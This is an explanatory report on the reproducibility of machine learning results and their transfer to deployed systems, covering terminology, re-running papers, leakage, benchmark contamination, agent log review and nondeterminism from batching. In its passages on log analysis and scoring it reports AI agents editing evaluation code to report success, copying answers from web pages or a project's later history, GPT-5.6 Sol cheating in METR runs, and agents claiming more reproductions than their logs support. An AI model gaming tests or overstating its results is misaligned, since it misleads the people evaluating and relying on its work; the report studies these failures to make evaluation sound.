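# Reproducibility of machine learning results and their transfer to deployed systems

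## What it means for a result to reproduce and to transfer

A machine learning result reproduces if someone who tries to obtain it again gets the same result. It transfers if it was measured on one model, in one test, and also holds for the system that people end up using. A result can easily reproduce without transferring. For example, a laboratory can reproduce a published accuracy figure to the last digit, and the figure can still be wrong for a compressed copy of the same model on a phone.

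A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Developers keep back a separate collection of examples, the test set, to see how the finished model does on material that played no part in training. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that many groups share so that they can compare their models. A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls the choice among them. At temperature zero, the program takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same model can give different answers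 to the same question.

Language model testing is still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

### Four verbs and their rival definitions

Four verbs carry fixed meanings from here on:

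- To *repeat* a result is to get the same output again with the same materials and the same setup.
- To *reproduce* it is to get the reported result, as an independent party, from the original data, code or description.
- To *replicate* it is to find that it holds again with new data, a new implementation or new training runs.
- A result *transfers* if it was true of the tested model and is also true of the deployed system in its conditions of use.

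Other authors use these words differently, sometimes with the opposite meanings. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review that collected 34 definitions of reproducibility, replication and related terms and found no agreed one. It also describes three groups of researchers. The first treats all the terms as synonyms. The second uses "reproduction" for regenerating a result from the original code and data, and "replication" for reaching a similar finding with new data. The third swaps those two meanings.

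The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher, awards badges to computer science papers whose results other people have checked. Its publications board swapped the definitions of "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A replicated result used to be one that a second team had obtained with the help of the original team's materials, but the second team must now develop its materials completely independently. ACM prints the version of the definitions on new badges, but a 2019 paper that uses the old definitions in its text has no label to show this.

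Even researchers trying to clear up the confusion disagree about what separates reproduction from replication. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Fewer than half (45.5%, adding up their three categories) were mainly about any of the three. The largest single group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two competing methods is better. Under Raff and colleagues' definitions, a different team reproduces a result if it uses the original code and data, and replicates it if it writes its own code. Desai and colleagues still count it as reproduction when a team writes new code from the published description or translates a program from one machine learning library to another. For them, replication means changing the implementation on purpose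 to see whether the finding still holds.

The two groups classify the same project differently. Edward Raff, the first author of the 2024 survey, had earlier tried to re-implement the methods of 255 papers without using the original code, and succeeded for 63.5% of them. Raff and colleagues call this a test of replicability, while Desai and colleagues call it a test of reproducibility. Anyone who quotes the 63.5% as "the reproducibility rate" or "the replication rate" of machine learning is therefore using one group's definition over the other's, probably without noticing.

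This report follows Desai and colleagues on this point, because the aim of such a project is to find out whether the paper's own result can be obtained again. The boundary is not sharp, since it depends partly on what the second team was trying to do. This report's usage is narrower than theirs in one respect. They count a reproduction as successful only if the second team also checks that the original experiment was correct. Here, "reproduce" means only getting the same result, since a flawed experiment can give the same flawed number to everyone who runs it.

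NIST's (1994) guidance on measurement uncertainty defines repeatability as agreement between measurements of a physical quantity under the same conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under changed conditions. The change may be in the instrument, method, observer, place, time or conditions of use, so this sense of reproducibility is far wider than any in computing. A note to the definition adds that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed. This rule is more useful than any choice of label. If an author writes that a second team ran her code on her data on its own machines, the reader doesn't need to know which definition of reproducibility she prefers.

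Transfer has no settled name in this literature. Desai and colleagues, for example, discuss a 2018 study of neural networks that detect pneumonia. On test images from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data, the networks reached an AUC of up to 0.931 (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). At other hospital systems they did significantly worse. The researchers found that networks could identify the hospital system an image came from with over 99.95% accuracy, so a network could score well by using differences between hospitals, such as how common pneumonia was in each, instead of signs of disease. Desai and colleagues call this a failure of direct replication. In the terms used here, the result failed to transfer, because the same trained networks were tested on different patients and nobody had disputed the 0.931 or retrained the networks. Knowing that the original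 figure reproduces is of little use to a hospital considering whether to buy such a system.

### Three things that people replicate

People also apply the word "replication" to findings, models and trials alike. This ambiguity matters more for safety claims than the disagreement over labels.

Scientists replicate a finding: other researchers, with their own data or their own programs, look for the same effect.

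*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) discusses how engineers replicate a model for aircraft software. Developers train the model on ordinary computers, but it has to run on certified onboard equipment. Replication here means that the onboard version computes what the trained model computed. The strictest definition requires identical outputs for every input in the dataset. A looser one allows the outputs to differ by a set margin, provided that the properties the developers verified on the trained model still hold.

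Experimenters replicate a trial when they do the same thing to the same object several times and see how much the results vary. The international vocabulary of metrology, quoted in an appendix to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), uses the phrase "replicate measurements on the same or similar objects" in this sense. Asking a language model the same question twenty times is a replication of this kind.

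Suppose a supplier writes that ten replications confirmed its model's error rate. If ten outside teams each collected new data, that is strong evidence for the finding, though the teams may all have tested models that differ from the one on sale. If the supplier installed the model on ten devices and compared outputs, it has evidence that the copies are faithful, but not that the model is accurate. If it ran one program ten times on one machine with fixed inputs and no randomness, every run should have produced the same number, so the ten runs provide about as much evidence as one.

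A claim can also depend on replication without mentioning it. For example, developers might test the full-size model once and report that "the app's classifier is 90% accurate". Anyone who believes this about the app is assuming that the smaller copy on the phone gives nearly the same outputs, that the one test run was typical, and that another group with other images would have found something similar. Each assumption might be true, but the sentence includes none of them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related criticism of benchmark reports, that common ways of analysing the results may rely on implicit assumptions and conflate different notions of performance.

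### From training procedure to system in use

There are usually several objects between the training code and the user, all with the same model name. Asking which one was tested helps to find the hidden assumption.

| Object | What it is | What can change in getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | The data, code and settings that produce a model | The written description may omit data, settings or software versions |
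| Trained model | The network with its learned weights, in the software that trained it | Random starting weights and the order of examples differ from run to run |
| Exported description | A file that sets out the model's operations and weights independently of training | Exporting and importing software may interpret an operation differently |
| Implementation | The program, number format and hardware that compute the outputs | Numbers may have fewer digits, and additions may happen in another order |
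| Served system | The implementation plus the routing, settings, instructions, filters and tools that a user reaches | The operator may alter any of these, or swap the weights, under an unchanged name |
| System in use | The served system with its real users and inputs | People bring inputs and purposes that no test covered |

Not every case has all six. A researcher may run the trained model directly and never export it, and an outsider who tests a commercial language model over the internet sees only the served system.

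The same training procedure can produce very different models. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 training runs of a small network, LeNet5, with identical settings gave accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. An accuracy of 8.6% suggests that at least one run failed to learn anything, so the range does not show how much runs ordinarily vary. It does show that a claim about one trained model can be very different from a claim about the method that produced it.

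Aviation engineers have done the most careful work on the middle of the chain. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes the common practice, in which the training software or a designer exports the model and the deployment software imports it, so two separate programs have to interpret every operation the same way. The draft aviation standard ED-324 puts an unambiguous description of the model between the two programs. Valot and colleagues explain that if the onboard version provably keeps the meaning of that description, the tests on the trained model also count for the onboard version, and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat them on the target.

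Raff and colleagues cite several studies that found large and statistically significant changes in accuracy after changing only the implementation or hardware. Valot and colleagues, however, found that converted versions of several industrial models could satisfy the same properties as the originals, even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer. These findings are compatible because the studies that Raff and colleagues cite are largely about training on different platforms, where small numerical differences can build up over many steps, whereas Valot and colleagues converted models that were already trained.

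*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "external validity" to mean whether results from test conditions generalise to real ones. It advises testers to match prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty to real use as far as is practical. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate both external validity and reproducibility.

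### The four parts of a claim

A claim that other people can check specifies its object, the conditions, the measure, and the tolerance. The metrologists' rule covers changed conditions, and ACM's definitions cover tolerance by requiring agreement "with stated precision". ACM's older badge rules said explicitly that exact agreement was neither required nor expected. The results had to agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and any differences should not change the paper's main claims.

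Take an ordinary sentence: "ResNet-50 is 76% accurate." ResNet-50 is a well-known network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

A model's name may not identify a single set of weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers two sets under the name ResNet-50, an older one with an accuracy of 76.130% and a newer one, trained with a different recipe, with 80.858%. Both files are 97.8 MB, so their size can't be used to tell which one a program has loaded. A programmer who asks for the best available weights currently gets the newer set, but this may change between versions of the library.

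PyTorch's documentation also gives the test conditions for the older weights. The test images come from the ImageNet-1K benchmark. The software resizes each image to 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224, and rescales the colour values with fixed constants. These steps are part of the test, so someone who skips the cropping is running a different one.

These percentages measure how often the network's first choice is the right label. If the right label only has to be among the first five choices, the newer weights score 95.434%. Both measures are called "accuracy", and neither would show that a copy of the network gets different images wrong if it gets the same number wrong. For someone who cares about particular images, the better measure is how often the copy and the original give an image the same label.

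The tolerance still has to be chosen to suit the purpose of the comparison, since reporting a result to three decimal places doesn't set one. Half a percentage point either way is tight enough to check that a program has loaded the older weights rather than the newer ones, because the two sets' scores differ by 4.7 points, but it is too loose to decide whether a rival network at 76.3% is better.

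Filling the gaps gives a claim that a stranger can test: ResNet-50 with the older PyTorch weights ranks the correct label first for 76.130% of ImageNet-1K images after the listed resizing, cropping and rescaling, and a re-run on another machine should land within 0.1 percentage points of that figure. The 0.1 is only for illustration.

Now suppose a company converts the network to 8-bit numbers and uses it with a camera above a conveyor belt to sort parcels. The 8-bit version is a different network and needs its own accuracy figure. PyTorch, for example, lists a separate accuracy of 69.494% for the 8-bit copy of the smaller ResNet-18, although that copy is made directly from the full-precision weights. The conditions also differ, because the images come from the camera instead of ImageNet, and parcels may not fit ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The 76.130% accuracy still holds for the original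 network and test, but for the sorting machine the company needs either a test on images from that camera or a reason to think the old figure carries over.

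## Re-running a published result, and errors that a successful re-run repeats

The most direct check on a published number is to run the experiment again. A second team gathers the code, data, trained weights, settings and software environment, re-runs the experiment, and compares its number with the published one. The team should decide beforehand how close the two numbers must be to count as a match, because people who have already seen their own result can usually find a reason to call it close enough.

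In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set up this procedure for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, to test AI agents. An agent here is a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, read files and work through many steps. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported the central claim, and fixed the measure, the published value and the score a run had to reach. One paper describes SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that handles both images and text. Its target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with 16 training examples per category. An agent had "reproduced" the paper if it ran the experiment itself and got this number within the tolerance, even though nobody re-ran the paper's other experiments.

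### What each missing item costs

Without the authors' code, the second team has to implement the method from the paper's description. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, covered 255 papers he had tried to re-implement this way. He hadn't recorded why attempts failed, but he remembered unclear notation, missing steps, formulas whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and small unreported settings that made a big difference. His longest attempt succeeded after four and a half years of on-and-off work.

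Missing data is harder to work around. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues chose 30 highly cited papers but excluded eight because reproducing them would have required collecting new data or obtaining special hardware. Badly described data was nearly as damaging. For five of the remaining 22 papers, the dataset available online didn't match the one in the paper. Four didn't specify how the data was divided into training, validation and test sets. The team couldn't reproduce any paper with either problem.

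In their table of problems, unspecified random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and confusion over which version of the code the authors had used appeared only in papers that did reproduce. This is poor evidence that such faults are harmless, because a team can only notice them in code it has, and nearly all the papers with code reproduced.

If the weights are missing, the second team has to train the model again. That takes computing time and produces a different model, whose score will differ somewhat from the original's. The worst case is a paper that depends on somebody else's model, reached over the internet, because nobody can run the experiments again once that model goes offline. SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, used AI agents to audit the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another large conference.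 Four of them relied on models that have since gone offline, according to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.

Published settings may be incomplete or may conflict with each other. For seven papers in RECLAIM, the released model card or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper, so a team that uses the released files doesn't run the experiment the paper describes.

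A different software environment can stop a run before it starts. Salunkhe and colleagues' computing cluster used a type of processor for which some software packages had no ready-made version, so one agent, MiniMax-M2.7, failed on five papers. A stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved the same problem on one paper by rebuilding the package from source code. On another paper, it substituted its own untested version, and the grader disqualified the run.

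A helpful author can make up for a lot of this. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He points out that some of that gap may come from his own motivation, since a reply is a reason to keep trying. The gap still suggests that many papers are missing something their authors could supply by email.

### How often it works

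Published success rates run from about 8% to 100%, largely because the studies set different tasks.

Raff's 63.5% is the success rate of one skilled person who worked without the authors' code between 2012 and 2017. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, and he was lenient about large speed-ups. If the authors claimed a 700-fold gain, he would accept 300-fold. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that he wanted for his own software library, and he could also use lecture notes for those, which probably raised his rate. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, so his figure is hard to apply to current research. He found no relation between success and year of publication in papers going back to 1984, so his data show no sign that reproducibility was getting worse.

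Gundersen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 papers, using the original code where it was public. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 with data alone (33%). The "partly" category is generous, since it includes a paper with 68 experiments, of which about 1% gave a consistent result and 10% failed, while the team ran out of time for the rest.

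These two percentages have since travelled a long way. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check the documentation of 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To turn this into a reproduction rate, they multiplied the share of papers in each category by Gundersen and colleagues' success rates. For 2024 that gives

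0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%,

where 0.27 is the share with public data only. The same sum for 2014 gives 28%. Coakley and colleagues say plainly that they inferred these rates and didn't test them. But the 86% rests on seven papers, none later than 2016. With the Wilson formula, the method they use for their margins of error, seven papers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%, and the 15 papers behind the 33% with anything from 15% to 58%. The rise in sharing is solid. The claim that 64% of AI papers now reproduce is much weaker.

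Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility with checklists, on which authors state whether they have provided details such as code, data and settings. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. Coakley and colleagues conclude that the improvement began before the checklists and reflects a broader move towards open science. This seems right for code at NeurIPS, where the share of papers with public code grew by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 after it. But the share of NeurIPS papers that specify their hardware grew by 0.81 points a year before the checklist and 11.74 after it. Authors may have started reporting hardware for other reasons at the same time, but the checklist is the obvious explanation.

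A ticked box doesn't guarantee much, because hardly anyone verifies it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of them. The agent could find the code that produced every result it traced for only eight papers. Some of the missing code may exist where the agent didn't look, but eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it had reported and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

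Agents reproduce results much less often when the code is missing. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each paper in RECLAIM. The best agent reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) when the authors had released code, data and weights, and nine of 33 (27%) when it had to train the model itself. Without code, the best agent reproduced five of 33 (15%). Failed runs used on average 29% of their allowed computing time, so time wasn't the limit. A common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

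These are not failure rates for the papers. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but its result missed the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether these misses came from agent errors, ordinary variation or errors in the paper. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and stronger agents might do much better.

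AI agents can now do most of the labour of re-running a paper's code when that code already works. CORE-Bench tests agents on this task by giving them the code and data of papers whose code is known to run. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and the next four each solved 97.4%. It also reports a small randomised trial on 20 papers, in which people working with an agent finished in less than half the time of people working alone. Much of the remaining difficulty is in getting from an ordinary paper's release to code that works.

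Two large efforts on ICML 2026 papers tried to cover more than one claim per paper, and their results are harder to interpret. SAI completed 105 reproductions, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 程 gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above the 80% threshold is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which total is used. These are SAI's own figures, relayed by the press, and SAI sells research review, so they deserve some caution. 机器之心 reports that a full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000, whereas Salunkhe and colleagues spent about $12 per attempt on the cheapest experiment in each paper.

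The other effort was a public challenge that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran in July and August 2026. Participants used coding agents to check papers claim by claim. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a summary by Abid, reports that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, about 12%. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and someone falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Some of the supposed falsifications were themselves wrong, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

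### Leakage

Re-running the original code repeats its mistakes, including any bugs that improve the results, as The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out. That is one argument for re-implementing a method from its description, as Raff did, even though this succeeds less often.

The best-studied mistake of this kind is leakage, in which training or model selection uses information that would not be available when the model is used. The test score is then too high every time the experiment is run. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and distinguished eight kinds.

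| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A developer scores a model on the examples it learned from |
| Joint preparation of training and test data | A program fills gaps in the test data with values estimated from both sets |
| Joint selection of inputs | A biologist picks the genes most closely linked to a disease using all patients, then splits them into two sets |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in the training set and the test set |
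| Inputs that give away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from a list that includes blood pressure drugs |
| Training on the future | A model that will forecast next year learns from years later than its test year |
| Related examples in both sets | Scans of one patient appear on both sides of the split |
| An unrepresentative test set | A researcher leaves out the borderline cases |

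The last row is leakage only in a loose sense, since no information about particular answers reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a higher test score than the model would get on the cases people care about.

Their main case study is civil war prediction, in which political scientists try to forecast whether a war will break out in a given country in a given year. Political scientists have traditionally used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs, such as national income and population, and turns the sum into a probability. In several papers, researchers reported that newer, more complex methods did far better. One of these, the random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up irregular patterns that logistic regression misses.

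Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on the subject that had code and data available. Four of them claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

Missing values are the easiest example of how this happens. Historical data on poor and war-torn countries has many gaps, and in a 2016 comparison of random forests with logistic regression, Muchlinski and colleagues filled them in for the training and test data together. Suppose two rows of the test set have no figure for national income, and war broke out in one of them. A program that uses the outcomes to fill the gaps will give that row an income typical of countries at war, and the other an income typical of countries at peace. The model is then supposed to be tested without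 access to the outcomes, but the filled-in incomes already contain information about them. A random forest is good at picking up such traces, so it gains more from the leak than logistic regression does, and both the scores and the comparison between the two methods are wrong.

A colleague who downloaded and ran the files would have reproduced the published advantage. Two later teams reused the filled-in dataset in their own papers, which therefore had the same leak. The correct procedure is to split the data first, then use only the training part to work out how to fill the gaps.

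Sharing code and data is still useful. Kapoor and Narayanan could find these errors only because they had both. They found them by tracing where each input came from and checking whether a forecaster would have had it at the time. Few reproduction studies include that step, so a reproduction rate can't be read as the share of papers that are right.

### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

With language models, the most common form of leakage is contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers are in the text the model learned from. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of material from the internet, where most benchmarks are also available. Contamination could affect RECLAIM because all four agents are newer than the papers. An agent may use a fix it learned from a paper's public code during training and get credit for reproducing the result.

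SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model must write a fix for each bug, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems, and for some time AI companies used it as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and withdrew its support, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct fixes.

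That comes to at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI picked the 138 because models did badly on them, so the proportion is probably lower among the other problems. But even 16% is a lot for a benchmark on which companies compete over a point or two.

Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A test that accepts only the original programmer's repair fails a good engineer who solves the problem another way, but passes a model that has memorized that repair. A higher score near the top of the scale on SWE-bench Verified could therefore partly reflect more memorization. Any laboratory could reproduce such a score exactly with the same model and tests, but that wouldn't make it a better measure of programming ability.

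### Reading the logs

An agent may take thousands of steps before its run is graded as a pass or a fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators have to read the logs of those steps, which show what the agent was given, what it did, and how the grader judged the outcome. They went through hundreds of logs and checked the patterns they saw against reports from groups that test advanced models.

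Many successes turned out to be invalid. On computer security tests, agents had found the answers in blog posts. On programming tasks, agents had looked up the project's later history, which contained the fix. Others had changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

Reading the logs also uncovers correct runs that were scored as failures. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and an overly strict tolerance in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's. Kirgis and colleagues themselves studied a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline. They measured how often an agent completes a task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this measure understate the best agents' performance by nearly 50%.

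CORE-Bench is a good example because it tests reproducibility itself. In the original version, an agent was supposed to run a paper's code and report the result. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer left in an output file from an earlier run. They also found 15 other errors, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. These faults were hard to find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. A benchmark that looked sound when it was new may therefore need checking again once models become good at it.

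An agent's report that it reproduced a result needs to be checked against the log. In RECLAIM, the grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified and to trace every number to the run that produced it. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the grader confirmed 27 of its runs. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the grader's scores. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with the grader's (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not well enough to justify relying on the automatic verdict for a single important paper.

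How much an evaluator needs to read depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's database, and that the evaluator should worry mainly about missing a case. Correcting a benchmark score takes more work, because someone has to classify every run by the same rule.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

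People who agree about what happened in each run may still disagree about how to score it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had this problem in June 2026 when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its test runs. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours.

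The highest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same tasks. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out gives a figure in between. The spread is probably so wide because the results are near or beyond the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May 2026, METR had already said that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It does not describe any of the three figures as robust.

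Which scoring rule is better depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that plans to give the model long jobs should count cheating as failure, because it can't use work done that way. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might not want to discard those runs, although a run that succeeded through a scoring fault is poor evidence that the model could have done the task. Re-running METR's analysis would not show which rule to use, since the same logs give 11.3 hours under one rule and over 270 under another.

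## Getting the same output twice: seeds, rounding and batching

Language model results are often hard to repeat even on one's own setup, which should be easier than reproducing a paper. Researchers usually fix the random seed so that the program draws the same random numbers every time. At temperature zero the program draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect, but the answers can still differ between runs.

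A seed isn't enough at higher temperatures either, because it fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. To choose a token, a program can lay the candidates' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and take the token on which its random number lands. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64% for the word "know" at the same point in two answers to the same question. If "know" comes first and the random number is 0.48, the program writes "know" with the first probability and another word with the second.

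### Why the order of additions matters

Computers do most of this work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but the next one, 16,777,217, needs 25 digits, so the computer rounds it back down. As a result,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

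In exact arithmetic both sums are 1. Here the first loses the 1 before the subtraction, and the second doesn't. Neither result is a malfunction, because this arithmetic is non-associative, which means that the grouping of the additions can change the total.

Language models usually run in coarser formats. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16) keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256. Each number inside a network is typically a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so rounding errors can occur at many steps. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all tiny.

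### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. At temperature zero, the model picks the most probable token, which is usually so far ahead that a small error in the logits doesn't change the choice. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, however, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so the two answers continued with different words.

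The model computes each new token from the ones before it, so every later token depends on the changed word. The answers can then diverge without any further rounding differences. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small model, first one at a time and then on a server handling varying numbers of requests together. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. For most requests, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long.

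Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer would change about 10% of the time and a 30,000-token answer about 95% of the time. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only illustrative, but reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do produce texts of that length.

### Batch size and the missing cause

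According to He's post, parallel processing on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, does not explain why the order of the additions changes when these models are in use. This contradicts a common explanation, that a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and the total depends on which part finishes first. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit, although the GPU was working in parallel. The finishing order affects the total only if a program uses "atomic adds", which add each partial result as it arrives, and the computation of a model's output normally has none.

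According to He, outputs differ because the batch changes. A server computes many users' requests together, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. To add a, b, c and d for a single request, a kernel may use two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both processors are already busy, so each adds all the numbers for one request at a time, from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The same request then gets a slightly different total because the server is processing three others with it.

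Given exactly the same batch, the server would compute the same outputs, so its operator can truthfully call it deterministic. But a user can't see the other requests in the batch and gets answers that change for no visible reason.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the kernels with ones whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

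This is strong evidence about that server, since changing the kernels removed all the variation. The post also claims that changes in load are the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers. This is plausible but harder to check, because outsiders can't see a commercial provider's kernels, and the provider may also change the hardware or the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest source of variation, but it takes this from He's post, so it isn't a second measurement.

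### Batch-invariant computation

A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result, to the last bit, regardless of its position in the batch and what else the batch contains. To achieve this, the kernels have to add each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the load.

The simplest way to make matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this was about 20% slower than the chip maker's own library. Attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones, is harder. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 to keep the GPU busy, and into a different number of parts under another load. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, so it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three parts of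 256 and one of 232.

Besides changing the batch, a server may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, gave identical logits under such changes. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode did so in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B with the same attention kernel, it did so in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server cut the prompt into different pieces. Most last-bit differences never change a token, so users would notice far fewer mismatches. Still, using a deterministic mode is not enough to establish that outputs repeat, because the same mode can work for one model and fail for another.

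Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and kernels keep the order of the rounded operations fixed, whereas many proofs about neural networks ignore rounding. The proof assumes that the compiler, which turns the kernels into machine instructions, works correctly.

### How much the results change

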